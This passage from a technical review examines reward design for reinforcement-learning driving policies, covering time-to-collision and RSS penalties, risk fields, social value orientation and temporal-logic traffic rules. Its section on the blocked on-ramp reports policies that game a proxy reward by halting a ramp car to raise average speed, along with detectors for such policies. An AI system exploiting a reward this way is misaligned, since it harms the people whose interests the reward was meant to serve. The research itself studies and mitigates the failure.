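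Zhu and colleagues attribute the failure to a small error at the start of each plan. In plans made after training on the plan reward, the first segment was on average 0.70 metres per second faster than the car's current speed. The car drives that segment, the next plan starts from the higher speed, and the error repeats. If the error stayed constant, the car would gain about 5 metres per second (18 km/h) in four seconds.

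This error barely affects the plan score. When Zhu and colleagues made the first segment of recorded human paths 1 metre per second faster and left the later speeds unchanged, the average score changed by less than 0.001. The offset was already 0.64 metres per second after imitation, so the score's insensitivity better explains why the plan reward failed to correct the planner than why collisions increased further.

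Their own method updates the car's speed and position from its successive plans, but still takes the camera images from the recording. It then applies the score to the resulting drive. That change alone raised success from 78.1 to 94.4 per cent. Adding a reward for keeping the first speed change within the human range raised it to 95.2 per cent and reduced the offset to −0.07 metres per second. A simulated drive took 0.9 seconds to compute this way, compared with 17 seconds when a model generated the images.

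On NAVSIM data, by contrast, success rose from 88.3 per cent after imitation to 89.6 per cent with the plan reward, and collisions fell from 4.4 to 3.1 per cent. The plan score rose on both datasets, so a team could not have used it to detect that the car was driving worse on one of them.

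## Time-to-collision and other risk measures as reward terms

If a reward penalizes only collisions, a car that passes 10 centimetres from a cyclist scores the same as one that passes 2 metres away. Once a policy crashes on only one drive in a thousand, the learning algorithm gets no information from the other 999 about how close the car came to crashing. Many designers therefore add a surrogate safety measure, a proxy for crash risk when no crash has occurred, and reduce the reward at every step where it indicates danger. *A Risk-Field Enhanced Closed-Loop Digital Twin Framework for Autonomous Driving Safety Validation* (2026) gives the usual justification, that such a term guides the policy before a collision happens and helps it learn smoother avoidance.

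### Time-to-collision, headway and safe distance

Time-to-collision is the time until two vehicles touch if neither changes speed or path. For one car following another,

time-to-collision = gap / (rear speed − front speed)

and it is infinite unless the rear car is closing in. According to *Addressing unobserved heterogeneity at road user level* (2022), two common thresholds are 3 seconds for a slight conflict and 1.5 seconds for a severe one.

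Time headway divides the same gap by the rear car's own speed:

time headway = gap / rear speed

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) instead asks how large the gap has to be. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, proposed it at the driver-assistance company Mobileye as a mathematical version of the legal duty of care. It assumes a bad case: the front car brakes as hard as b_max, while the rear car accelerates at a for a response time ρ and then brakes at only b_min. The smallest safe gap is

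d = vᵣρ + ½aρ² + (vᵣ + ρa)²/(2b_min) − v_f²/(2b_max)

or zero if that is negative, where vᵣ and v_f are the rear and front speeds. A rear car that always responds in the prescribed way to an unsafe gap never hits the car in front, provided the assumptions hold.

Suppose a car at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) is 30 metres behind one at 15 metres per second. Its time-to-collision is 30/5 = 6 seconds and its headway is 30/20 = 1.5 seconds. With ρ = 0.3 seconds, a = 6, b_min = 4 and b_max = 8 metres per second squared, the safe gap is

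6 + 0.27 + 59.4 − 14.1 = 51.6 metres

So time-to-collision gives no cause for alarm, while RSS calls the gap unsafe. The measures disagree even more in other cases:

| Rear speed | Front speed | Gap | Time-to-collision | Headway | RSS safe gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m/s | 15 m/s | 30 m | 6 s | 1.5 s | 51.6 m |
| 20 m/s | 20 m/s | 5 m | infinite | 0.25 s | 40.7 m |
| 30 m/s | 0 m/s | 45 m | 1.5 s | 1.5 s | 135.7 m |

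The RSS distances depend heavily on the parameter values. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that a very large b_max makes driving extremely defensive, because in the limit the car treats every vehicle ahead as if it were standing still. They want regulators to set these values.

### Fixed and growing penalties

The simplest reward term deducts a fixed amount whenever time-to-collision is below a threshold. *RefineDrive* (2026), which trains a planner on whole candidate paths, argues that a pass-or-fail check can't rank two unsafe paths or distinguish a wide margin from a narrow one. It adds a continuous score based on the smallest margin and the time of the first violation, and rewards progress only on paths that pass the check.

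Other designers use a penalty that grows as time-to-collision shrinks. Benabdelouahad, Hacini and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Conditioned Attention*, use a straight line below 1.5 seconds. *Deep reinforcement learning-based longitudinal control strategy for automated vehicles at signalised intersections* (2025) uses a square below 4 seconds and deducts 50 points for a collision. *Safe, Efficient, and Comfortable Velocity Control based on Reinforcement Learning* (2019) uses a logarithm below 7 seconds, a limit that a tenth of the time-to-collision values in recorded car-following fell below. Per step, before any further weighting, the three forms give:

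| Time-to-collision | −0.2(1 − TTC/1.5) | (TTC/4)² − 1 | log(TTC/7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 s | 0 | 0 | −0.15 |
| 3 s | 0 | −0.44 | −0.85 |
| 1 s | −0.07 | −0.94 | −1.95 |
| 0.1 s | −0.19 | −1.00 | −4.25 |

The squared form is steepest at its threshold and almost flat just before impact, so in an emergency the car earns little reward for gaining another half second. The logarithmic form gets steeper as impact approaches, so the same gain earns the most in an emergency. The linear form never deducts more than 0.2 points, the same amount its reward function gives for any forward progress in a step.

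A designer can also multiply the progress reward by a risk factor instead of subtracting a risk penalty from it. *Beyond Policy Support* (2026) multiplies progress by several factors, including one for time-to-collision, and keeps each factor at 0.1 or more so that bad driving shrinks the reward without changing its sign. With these factors alone, risky progress would always earn more than no progress until the car crashed, but the paper also subtracts a penalty when time-to-collision becomes nearly critical.

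### What a policy can gain from the blind spots

A car driving 5 metres behind another, both at 20 metres per second, receives no penalty under any of the three formulas. If the front car then brakes at 8 metres per second squared and the rear car starts braking 0.3 seconds later at 4 metres per second squared, they collide 1.3 seconds after the front car began braking, with a speed difference of about 6.5 metres per second. Time-to-collision falls from infinity to under 2 seconds before the rear car starts braking. A policy that gains from staying close, for example because other drivers can't cut in, can tailgate without penalty as long as it matches the speed of the car ahead.

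A second term can close this gap. *How to Brake?* (2025) combines a time-to-collision penalty with a distance penalty, and *Automated Driving with Evolution Capability* (2024) bases its risk term on headway to the vehicles in front and behind.

Thresholds can also make the penalty start too late. A car can approach a stationary queue at full speed without penalty until its time-to-collision reaches the threshold. To stop in the remaining distance, it then has to brake at a rate equal to its speed divided by twice the threshold. With a threshold of 1.5 seconds and a speed of 30 metres per second, that is 10 metres per second squared. This is harder than the 8 assumed above for emergency braking, so the crash is already unavoidable when the penalty begins.

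Raising the threshold to 4 seconds fixes this but penalizes ordinary driving. A car that brakes gently at 2 metres per second squared and stops 2 metres behind the queue has a time-to-collision below 4 seconds for about 7.5 seconds, whereas it is below the shorter threshold for only 1 second. The policy can reduce the penalty by stopping far back from the queue, which is not the intended behavior.

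A time-to-collision formula that covers only the vehicle ahead in the lane also misses crossing traffic. Two cars that are each 20 metres from the same crossing point and travelling at 10 metres per second will collide in 2 seconds, but neither is ahead of the other in its lane. Similarly, a car drifting sideways at 0.5 metres per second towards a neighbour 1 metre away will touch it in 2 seconds while the gap ahead stays clear. *Two-dimensional time-to-collision measures for articulated vehicles* (2025) notes that the conventional formula leaves out sideswipes, and *Beyond 1D and oversimplified kinematics* (2023) reports that time-based measures in general have trouble with crossing paths and lane changes.

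In a formula meant for all directions, Benabdelouahad and colleagues write the closing speed as the difference between the two cars' values of v, multiplied by the cosine of an angle. If v means speed, as the separate heading angle suggests, the formula wrongly gives a closing speed of zero for two cars approaching head-on at equal speed.

Stricter measures can keep the car from entering traffic. At 20 metres per second and with the parameters above, RSS requires 40.7 metres between vehicles. If a designer penalises any shorter gap in front or behind, a 5-metre car needs an opening of about 86 metres to merge without a penalty, but drivers who keep a two-second headway leave only 40. Waiting on the slip road avoids the penalty, so the car merges only if the reward for progress exceeds it. RSS itself does not require such a large opening, since it holds the rear car responsible for its own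 following distance, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reject as over-cautious any rule that forbids lane changes that affect other drivers.

### A risk term built on safe distances

Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues (2025) designed a reward meant to cover most of these cases in *Balancing Progress and Safety*. They were responding to a problem they credit to Knox and colleagues, in which a car hits an obstacle because waiting behind it would bring a larger penalty than the collision.

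Their risk term surrounds each vehicle with an ellipse-like field:

penalty = [((|dₓ| − cₓ)/rₓ)^Pₓ + ((|d_y| − c_y)/r_y)^P_y + 1]^(−4)

Here dₓ and d_y are the distances between the two centres along and across the road, cₓ and c_y are the distances at which the bodies touch, and rₓ and r_y are the desired clearances. The penalty is 1 at contact, 2⁻⁴ (about 0.06) at the desired clearance in one direction, and soon negligible beyond that. The exponents Pₓ and P_y are 2 or 4, depending on which direction matters more for the type of encounter.

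The team calculates this penalty twice, once with fixed clearances of 2 metres lengthwise and 0.5 metres sideways, and once with clearances from an extended version of RSS, using the parameter values above. For vehicles on crossing paths, they replace the second calculation with a two-dimensional time-to-collision that assumes both vehicles accelerate towards each other, and they penalize values below 7 seconds on a logarithmic scale. Each calculation has a weight of 0.5, and the penalty counts only the most dangerous neighbour.

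This largely removes the reward for tailgating, although the printed formula needs correcting so that the sideways term is zero when one car is directly behind the other. With that correction, if both cars are travelling at 4 metres per second, the following car loses about 0.47 points per step at a gap of 2 metres and 0.02 at 5 metres. It earns 0.67 for progress at either gap, so it scores higher by dropping back.

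The rest of the reward follows a priority order borrowed from rulebooks, which rank driving rules. Progress and risk have a weight of 1, driving style 0.25 and comfort 0.0625, and breaking a traffic rule subtracts 1 point. Most terms range over about one point, which makes the weights easier to compare. But the reward still adds the terms together, so a large enough gain in progress can offset risk.

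The car earns up to 50 points for reaching the goal, loses 50 for leaving the road, and loses between 25 and 50 for a collision, depending on speed. Running out of time carries no penalty, so that the car is free to wait. But it still loses 0.125 points per step while stationary, because the style term compares its speed with a desired 4 metres per second. Without discounting, the car loses 25 points by waiting for 200 steps, the same as for a collision at almost zero speed, so the original problem remains, though it is smaller.

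Abouelazm and colleagues ran their experiment at junctions without traffic lights in one CARLA town. The policy took a camera image and a lidar scan as input and chose a target speed and a lateral offset, which a conventional planner turned into a path. They trained the policy on seven junctions and tested it on three others at three traffic densities. The two baselines used parts of their reward, one with only rules and progress and the other with style and comfort as well.

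| Traffic density | Reward | Success | Collisions | Left the road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Rules and progress | 34.2% | 42.5% | 23.2% |
| 0.5 | With style and comfort | 64.0% | 35.5% | 0.2% |
| 0.5 | With risk as well | 73.1% | 19.6% | 7.3% |
| 0.75 | Rules and progress | 26.6% | 55.6% | 17.7% |
| 0.75 | With style and comfort | 45.5% | 53.9% | 0.1% |
| 0.75 | With risk as well | 60.6% | 30.5% | 8.9% |
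| 1.0 | Rules and progress | 21.2% | 61.9% | 16.7% |
| 1.0 | With style and comfort | 36.3% | 62.7% | 0.0% |
| 1.0 | With risk as well | 48.4% | 38.8% | 12.8% |

The paper's headline result is a 21 per cent average reduction in collisions. This is a difference of 21 percentage points from the stronger baseline, or a relative reduction of around 40 per cent. The car also never ran out of time and covered more of its route, so it did not freeze.

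But the share of cars leaving the road rose by almost 10 percentage points on average, which offset nearly half of the improvement in collisions. Abouelazm and colleagues call this a necessary trade-off between keeping a safe distance and completing the task. The risk field may also contribute, since it encourages the car at every step to steer away from vehicles, while the road edge affects the reward only after the car has crossed it. The experiment supports having a risk term at these junctions, but it doesn't show that the elaborate one is better than a simple one, because neither baseline contains a plain time-to-collision or headway penalty.

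### Learning which of two places is riskier

All of these penalties depend on hand-picked thresholds and scales. In *Data-Driven Risk Fields for Safer End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Tian, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that nobody can say exactly how much riskier one spot on the road is than another, but that it is often clear which is riskier. Their system, DRiF, learns a risk map from such comparisons.

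For each recorded frame, a program samples 300 points around the car and sorts the risky ones into three classes. The most serious class contains points that the car and another vehicle would occupy at the same time. The second contains points where their paths cross at different times, and the third contains points that only another vehicle will occupy. The program labels pairs of points by comparing their classes, or by comparing a detailed score if both points are in the same class. Training penalizes the network only when it ranks a pair wrongly or by too small a margin.

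On Bench2Drive, a set of 220 CARLA routes, DRiF reached a driving score of 88.78, compared with 85.65 for the strongest baseline. The share of routes with a collision fell from 22.7 to 15.9 per cent. When Tian and colleagues trained the same network to reproduce the hand-written risk scores themselves, it scored 85.41, no better than the baseline. Removing the risk map cut the score to 62.40, but that drop probably overstates the map's contribution, because the baseline has no risk map either and scores over 20 points more.

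DRiF imitates recorded expert driving, so its risk map is a training aid and not a reward. The map ranks places by risk. To use it as a reward, designers would also have to decide how many metres of progress justify driving through a riskier place, a problem DRiF avoids.

### Faster learning or a different best policy

The main argument for dense risk terms is that they speed up learning. However, a penalty for every step below a threshold is not potential-based shaping, so it may change which policy is best.

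The most direct evidence that risk measures change the final policy comes from *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (2026), which trained cars at simulated junctions. Penalties based on time-to-collision and on a risk field sped up early learning, but the final policies were worse than those trained with a flat cost of 10 for a collision or for leaving the road or route. The paper suggests that risk measures cover only certain kinds of danger and so discourage the policy from exploring other solutions. It gives no figures for this comparison, which limits the strength of the evidence.

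Other experiments found small or unclear effects. In *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025), the collision rate was 13.7 per cent with a penalty for coming within half a metre of another vehicle and 15.2 per cent without it, but results varied by 4 to 5 percentage points between training runs. Cars failed to finish in time about equally often with and without the penalty (1.4 and 1.5 per cent).

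Benabdelouahad and colleagues compared a reward for progress and avoiding violations with one that also penalised low time-to-collision and speeding and rewarded comfort. The share of drives without a violation was 97.26 per cent with the simpler reward and 97.44 per cent with the fuller one, a difference well within the spread between runs. In a separate set of 50 scenes, the policy trained with the fuller reward crashed or left the road 8 times, while the other policy never did. Eight is far more than expected from the fuller reward's overall violation rate, so the scenes may be unusual.

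They also measured how much weight each network gave to other vehicles while the risk was low. In 16 of 26 scenes, the network trained with the time-to-collision penalty gave them more weight, by 151 per cent on average. In the other 10, the difference was absent or reversed. So the penalty may change what the network monitors without making the car measurably safer.

A risk term can also affect the risk measure more than it affects crashes. *Safety-Critical Scenarios Emerge from Initial Scenes* (2026) trained simulated traffic to endanger a test car, so the reward encouraged risk instead of penalising it. Adding the time-to-collision term raised the share of time-to-collision values below 3 seconds from 7.1 to 10.0 per cent, clearly more than the variation between runs. The collision measure rose from 0.51 to 0.71, but each figure had a spread of more than 0.2, so this increase is less certain.

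Abouelazm and colleagues trained all their policies for the same number of steps, so their results don't show whether the risk term sped up learning or changed which behavior the reward favored. Training with and without the term for several lengths of time would help separate the two, if the policies were compared only on collisions, road departures and completed routes. If the policies trained with the term did better at first but the others caught up, that would suggest faster learning, whereas being overtaken would suggest that the term had made the best policy worse.

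A second test is to remove the term once the car drives well and continue training. If the term only sped up learning, the car should keep driving in much the same way. A team could also supply the same risk measure through potential-based shaping, which still guides learning but leaves the best policy unchanged. Both tests need a base reward with an adequate collision penalty. If that penalty is as small as in most of the rewards Knox and colleagues examined, removing the risk term could bring the crashes back, because the term had been making up for a faulty reward.

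## Costs to other road users that the reward leaves out

A car can avoid every crash and still make the road worse for other people. It might force a lorry to brake by pulling out, block a junction, frighten someone on a crossing or hold up traffic by driving slowly. A reward that covers only the car's own trip omits these effects, so the inconsiderate option scores higher whenever it is quicker. Economists call such harms to third parties externalities.

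Isele's intersection reward deducts 0.2 points when a car waits four seconds for a clear opening, but it has no penalty for setting off at once and making another driver brake hard.

### Whom to count

Knox and colleagues list those outside the car who bear costs from its driving: occupants of other vehicles, pedestrians, cyclists, the public body that maintains the roads, and everyone affected by pollution and climate change. Passengers, local residents, manufacturers, taxi companies and regulators also have a stake in how the car drives. The weight each group deserves may differ between vehicles and regions, so Knox and colleagues suggest that ideal reward design might need many reward functions, or one that takes context as an input.

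Measurement can't determine how much weight the reward should give each person's time. Suppose a car stops to let a pedestrian cross and holds up a bus with 40 people on board. A simulator can calculate how many seconds each person gains or loses, but not whether a bus passenger's second matters as much as the pedestrian's, or whether the car should favor the person who paid for it. Leaving someone out of the reward is also a choice, because it gives their time a weight of zero.

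In *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, Krügel and Uhl (2024) showed a representative sample of Germans interactive pictures of everyday traffic and asked how an automated car should drive. The driving that participants preferred differed significantly from driving that only avoids collisions, and they were willing to take on some risk themselves to benefit other road users. Accepting risk for others is easier in a survey than on the road, but the result is evidence against assuming that passengers want a car to protect only them.

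Some designers add reward terms for particular harms. *How to Brake?* trains the middle car in a line of three, and its collision-risk penalty covers the car behind as well as the one in front. *Z-Merge* (2025) penalizes a car for lengthening the queue on the main road or in the acceleration lane. It also penalizes merging cars more as they near the end of that lane, to stop them from stalling there.

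### The blocked on-ramp

A reward that includes every vehicle can still favor a policy that leaves a few of them worse off. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained a policy to control automated cars joining a simulated highway, where the other cars followed a standard model of human driving. The policy received the position and speed of each car it controlled and of the cars directly in front and behind, and it set the controlled cars' acceleration. The intended objective was short commutes with little acceleration, but the reward used average speed as a proxy for commute time.

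Policies with small neural networks merged their cars onto the highway, which slowed the traffic there slightly. Policies with larger networks stopped their cars on the ramp. Average speed rose because the many cars on the highway no longer had to make room, but the average commute became much longer because the people on the ramp were stuck.

The arithmetic is easy to reproduce with invented numbers. Suppose 20 cars are on the highway and one is on the ramp:

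| | Highway cars | Ramp car | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ramp car merges | 23.5 m/s | 20 m/s | 23.3 m/s |
| The ramp car stops | 25 m/s | 0 m/s | 23.8 m/s |

Stopping the ramp car lowers the average speed by about 1 metre per second, but the faster highway traffic raises it by 1.4. The loss stays the same however long the car has waited, whereas a penalty based on commute time would grow with the wait. Over one kilometre, merging delays the 20 highway drivers by about 51 seconds in total, so a ramp wait of a few minutes is longer than all the time they save.

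The behaviour changed abruptly, in what Pan and colleagues call a phase transition, so tests on a small policy would have given little warning. When they let a policy in the traffic simulator choose its acceleration more precisely, the true reward also fell, while the proxy reward stayed about the same. But greater capability lowered the true reward for only five of the nine flawed rewards they tried across four environments.

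The researchers also tested three detectors meant to flag bad policies by comparing their actions with those of a small, trusted policy. For the average-speed reward, the test used 23 policies, 7 of which one of the researchers had labelled problematic. Two detectors did little better than chance, rating a problematic policy as more suspect than an acceptable one 53 and 55 per cent of the time. The third did so 71 per cent of the time.

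In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) explain why average speed looks like a sensible reward. When the automated cars drive like people, higher average speeds go with shorter commutes. This correlation breaks down once training optimizes for speed. Pan and colleagues had found a negative correlation on this task, but measured it on drives by their own policies. Both results can hold because the correlation depends on how the cars drive.

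Laidlaw and colleagues' remedy is to keep the new policy close to a base policy, here the model of human driving. Training maximizes

proxy return − λ√χ²(μ‖μ_base)

where μ records how often the policy encounters each situation and takes each action, μ_base does the same for the base policy, and χ² measures how far the two differ. Suppose the base policy spends 1 per cent of its time stopped on the ramp. The square root is about 0.1 for a policy that spends 2 per cent of its time there and 4.9 for one that spends half its time there, so a brief wait costs little and blocking the ramp costs a lot. In their experiments this prevented reward hacking and still improved on the base policy.

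In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) train policies against the worst reward that has a given correlation with the proxy. These policies had better worst-case returns in five environments than policies trained with Laidlaw's method. The worst-case guarantee applies only if the policy avoids situations that the base policy never encounters.

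Neither method changes whose costs the reward includes. If the model of human driving cuts in on other people, a policy that stays close to it may do the same.

### Social value orientation

A more direct approach puts other people's rewards into the car's own. Social value orientation, a measure from psychology, describes how someone weighs their own gains against another person's. It expresses this as an angle φ:

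reward = cos(φ) × own reward + sin(φ) × others' reward

At 0 degrees, only the car's own reward counts (egoistic). At 45 degrees, its own reward and others' rewards count equally (prosocial), and at 90 degrees only others' rewards count (altruistic). At a negative angle, such as −45 degrees, the car is competitive and gains when others lose.

Suppose an automated car can slow down to let someone in from a ramp. This costs the car 2 seconds and saves the merging driver 6. With one point per second, slowing down scores:

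- At 0 degrees: 1 × (−2) + 0 × 6 = −2
- At 45 degrees: 0.71 × (−2) + 0.71 × 6 = 2.8

Keeping its speed scores 0, so the egoistic car drives on and the prosocial car makes room. The choice changes from driving on to making room when φ is about 18 degrees, where tan φ = 2/6.

Now suppose the reward also includes three cars behind, which lose 2 seconds each. The others' combined gain falls to zero, so making room scores −1.4 at 45 degrees, and the prosocial car drives on too. Its decision changes at the same angle because the reward includes more people.

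Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues (2019), in *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles*, used the same formula to predict human drivers. Their system models traffic as a game in which each driver maximizes a reward of this form. It predicts a driver's path for several possible angles, and treats the angle whose prediction best matches the driver's actual movements as the most likely. They tested it on 92 recorded merges on a Los Angeles highway, US 101:

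| Prediction method | Relative squared position error |
|---|---|
| Other cars simply keep to their lanes | 1.0 |
| Game with egoistic drivers | 0.947 |
| Game with the best fixed angle for each merge | 0.821 |
| Game with an angle updated during the merge | 0.753 |

Modelling the interaction reduced the error by 5 per cent, and estimating the angles brought the reduction to 25 per cent. Merging drivers appeared more competitive than the drivers they merged in front of.

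The estimated angle describes a driver's behaviour over a few seconds and may be a poor guide to their character. In one merge, a driver first appeared egoistic, then prosocial while dropping back to open a gap, then egoistic again after closing it. A driver who dropped back only to avoid being hit might look equally prosocial. The experiment also measures how well the formula predicts people's behaviour, so it doesn't establish what angle an automated car should have.

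### Cars trained to make room

In *Social Coordination and Altruism in Autonomous Driving*, Toghi, Valiente and colleagues (2021) trained four automated cars in simulated highway traffic with 20 human-style drivers and another vehicle that had to merge from a ramp. Each automated car's reward combined its own driving performance with the welfare of other automated cars and of human drivers, plus a bonus for a successful merge. The researchers weighted the two groups equally, reasoning that both carry people or goods.

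When the automated cars were egoistic and a human-style driver was merging, most merges failed. With social rewards the results depended on how many cars had them:

| Cars with a social reward | Failed merges | Episodes with a crash | Average distance travelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 74.4% | 74.5% | 268.5 m |
| All four | 12.2% | 12.8% | 334.4 m |

In one example, a car slowed down and changed lanes to open a gap while the others sped up. This held up traffic behind it, but on average both human-driven and automated cars travelled further than they did when the automated cars were egoistic.

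The size of the effect depends heavily on the set-up. Toghi and colleagues designed the scene so that no single car could make the merge possible, which makes the poor result for one considerate car unsurprising. Vehicles also could not stop on the ramp, so a driver who failed to merge hit a barrier, whereas on a real ramp many of those drivers would only be delayed.

They also trained cars at a range of angles and chose the one with the fewest crashes and failed merges, which lay between the extremes. *Robustness and Adaptability of Reinforcement Learning based Cooperative Autonomous Driving* (2022) likewise reports that neither pure egoism nor pure altruism is best.

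### How social rewards fail

Pure altruism can bring traffic to a halt. Suppose two cars reach a junction together and whichever goes first saves 3 seconds. At 90 degrees, which is pure altruism, each car scores higher if the other goes first, so both wait. At 45 degrees, either order scores the same, and better than both cars waiting, but the formula doesn't determine which car should go first.

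Endless yielding can happen at 45 degrees too. In the ramp example without traffic behind, the car gains 2.8 points for every driver it lets in. If 30 drivers are waiting, it scores highest by waiting a minute to let them all in. This reduces total delay, so the reward is working as written, but most people would expect the drivers to take turns.

Assertive people can exploit a car that reliably gives way. The virtual-reality experiment in *Deviant Behavior of Pedestrians*, where participants delivered pizzas in simulated traffic, starts from the possibility that stepping out in front of a conflict-avoiding car is worthwhile if the time saved outweighs the downside of breaking a social rule. *Altruistic Maneuver Planning for Cooperative Autonomous Vehicles Using Multi-agent Advantage Actor-Critic* (2021) assumes that all human drivers are egoistic, so its cars don't rely on anyone's courtesy,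 but this doesn't prepare them for drivers who become more selfish because the cars give way. The simulated drivers in Toghi's experiment follow a fixed model and can't learn to take advantage of the cars, so its results don't show how much of the benefit would last if drivers did learn.

Estimating how egoistic or altruistic each driver is offers some protection, but it disadvantages considerate drivers. In a simulated left turn by Schwarting and colleagues, the automated car waited for two egoistic drivers and then turned in front of an altruistic one, who slowed down for it. If automated cars did this everywhere, courteous drivers would bear most of the delay.

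Social rewards also tend to give more weight to nearby drivers. Toghi and colleagues divide each human driver's welfare by a power of the distance to the automated car. With an exponent of 1, a driver 10 metres away counts as much as ten drivers 100 metres back, so the car may help one person merge while delaying a long queue. Someone hidden behind a parked van doesn't count until the car detects them. Toghi's cars share what they observe, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

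Other rewards count one harm several times. *Interaction-aware Decision Making with Adaptive Strategies under Merging Scenarios* (2019) deducts 5 points for making another vehicle brake hard and 1 for any sudden braking within 50 metres of the merge point, so a single forced stop can incur both penalties in the joint reward. *Partial Attention in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe Multi-Agent Control* (2026) combines the average speeds on the highway and ramp, the time vehicles spend below a minimum speed, and each car's deviation from its desired speed, all of which worsen when a car is stuck on the ramp.

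### Charging a car for the delay it causes

A simulator can avoid both counting problems for travel time by running the same traffic with and without a given car. Psarou, Rams and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Autonomous Vehicle Routing Needs Social Awareness for Coexistence with Human Drivers*, used this method to train automated cars to choose routes through a city:

reward = −own travel time − β × delay caused to everyone else

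The delay the car causes, or its marginal cost, is the other vehicles' total travel time with the car present minus their total without it. It includes every other vehicle once, however far away that vehicle is.

In a simulation of Ingolstadt with 1,035 vehicles, Psarou and colleagues replaced 40 per cent of the human drivers with automated cars. Travel times changed as follows from the all-human baseline:

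| Automated cars' reward | Human drivers | Automated cars | All vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own travel time only | 1.66% longer | 3.74% shorter | 0.50% shorter |
| With delay to others, β = 0.1 | 1.06% longer | 3.79% shorter | 0.88% shorter |

The social term removed about a third of the extra delay to human drivers. The gain for automated cars is far smaller than the variation between training runs, so it is safer to conclude that the term did not harm them than that it helped them. An earlier study with this kind of reward, *Autonomous vehicles need social awareness to find optima in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2025), found that more than half of the socially aware cars had shorter trips in a real town's road network.

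Raising β to 0.2 helped human drivers by only another 0.1 percentage points, and the improvement across all vehicles fell by 0.5 points, to slightly less than with selfish cars. In a second town, overall travel times worsened at β = 1. At that value, a car's best route, given everyone else's choices, is the one that minimizes total travel time, so the reward matches the goal exactly and training is the more likely cause. Each car learns separately from a sum of small changes across hundreds of trips, and a larger β gives that noisy sum more influence.

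If only a minority of automated cars have the social term, those cars may also be at a disadvantage. When only the 10 per cent of automated cars with the most influence on traffic had the term, their trips became 0.18 per cent longer, while those of the other automated cars became 4.21 per cent shorter. Owners of cars with the term would therefore have a reason to switch it off.

The method also requires a lot of computation. Applying it to every automated car took about 4.1 million extra simulations, with only one routing decision per car per day, whereas a driving policy makes several decisions a second. The reward covers only travel time, so it doesn't penalize a car for frightening a pedestrian unless that slows someone down.

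### Rewards for pedestrians and cyclists

Most social driving rewards were designed for interactions with other cars, though *RACE-SM* (2024), which applies social value orientation to merging, cites earlier work that used the same concept to vary how a car behaves towards pedestrians. *SHRED* (Chang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists together through self-play and gives each group its own reward. Pedestrians have no lane-following term. They lose some reward for walking in the road and for unusual walking speeds, but can still wait at the kerb and occasionally jaywalk. Cyclists get a mild incentive to ride near the edge of the lane.

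SHRED scored 0.631 for realism on a benchmark that compares simulated traffic with recordings. A version in which all three groups shared the same rewards, physical movement and network components scored 0.604. Because the versions differ in all these ways, the gap doesn't show how much the separate rewards contributed. More realistic pedestrians at least give a car's policy practice with people who hesitate or step out.

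SHRED also doubles a vehicle's collision penalty if it hits a pedestrian. The doubling reflects pedestrians' greater vulnerability, but a factor of two is small by the standards of public safety policy. If a dented bumper costs $3,000 to repair, a death at USDOT's value of $14.2 million costs nearly 5,000 times as much. Many collisions with pedestrians are not fatal, so the right average factor would be lower than that.

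## Traffic rules written in temporal logic

Traffic law settles many conflicts between road users, such as who goes first at a junction, so designers could reward a car for obeying it. But Abouelazm and colleagues found that the traffic-rule terms in published rewards mostly cover basic duties, such as staying in the lane and keeping to the speed limit. The rewards they reviewed had no way to apply several laws at once, or to relax one when the situation requires it.

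A single moment often doesn't show whether a driver is obeying the law. A car 10 metres behind another on a motorway may have been tailgating for a minute, or the other car may have cut in a second ago. A car rolling over a stop line at walking pace may have just stopped there, or may not have stopped at all. Temporal logic is a notation for rules like these, which depend on the order and timing of events.

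### Always, eventually and until

A formula in temporal logic starts from statements that are true or false at each moment, such as "the light is green". It joins them with "not", "and", "or" and "if", and with operators that refer to time:

- G, "always": G(speed below 50 km/h)
- F, "eventually": F(car has left the junction)
- U, "until": (car stands still) U (light is green)

*Ensuring Safety at Intelligent Intersections* (2024) uses "always" and "eventually" in this way to specify how vehicles should cross a junction. "Stop, then yield" is written as (car is outside the junction) U (car has stopped and the way is clear).

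A temporal logic formula can easily permit the behavior it is meant to forbid. *Integrating LTL Constraints into PPO for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example G(intersection → F green), which requires a green light at some point after the car enters an intersection. A car that runs a red light satisfies this formula because the light turns green later. To forbid running the light, the formula would have to require a green light when the car enters.

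These operators belong to linear temporal logic, which orders events but can't express how long something lasts. Metric temporal logic adds time limits, so F[0,3] means "at some point in the next three seconds". Signal temporal logic also replaces true-or-false statements with numerical comparisons, such as "the gap minus the safe distance is above zero".

### The safe-distance rule after a cut-in

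*Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic* (Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues, 2020) translates German motorway law into formulas. It draws on the national traffic regulations, an international convention, court decisions and advice from lawyers. One rule requires a car to keep far enough back to avoid a collision if the vehicle ahead stops suddenly. If another vehicle cuts in, the car has a fixed time to restore the distance.

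The formula first needs a number for the safe distance. Maierhofer and colleagues use the equivalent of the Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) formula without acceleration during the reaction time:

d = v²/(2b) − v_f²/(2b_f) + vt

Here v and v_f are the speeds of the car and the vehicle in front. The braking rates b and b_f are 10 and 10.5 metres per second squared, and the reaction time t is 0.3 seconds. If both vehicles travel at 30 metres per second (108 km/h), d is 45 − 42.9 + 9 = 11.1 metres.

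The whole rule, with the conditions in plain words, is:

G(same lane ∧ other vehicle in front ∧ ¬O[0,3](cut-in begins) ⇒ gap > d)

The symbol ∧ means "and", ¬ means "not", and O[0,3] means "at least once in the past three seconds". The rule therefore requires the gap to exceed d whenever another vehicle is ahead in the same lane and did not start cutting in within the past three seconds. The three seconds are counted from the start of the cut-in. If they were counted from the latest moment of cutting in, a vehicle that straddled the lane marking would keep extending the following vehicle's exemption.

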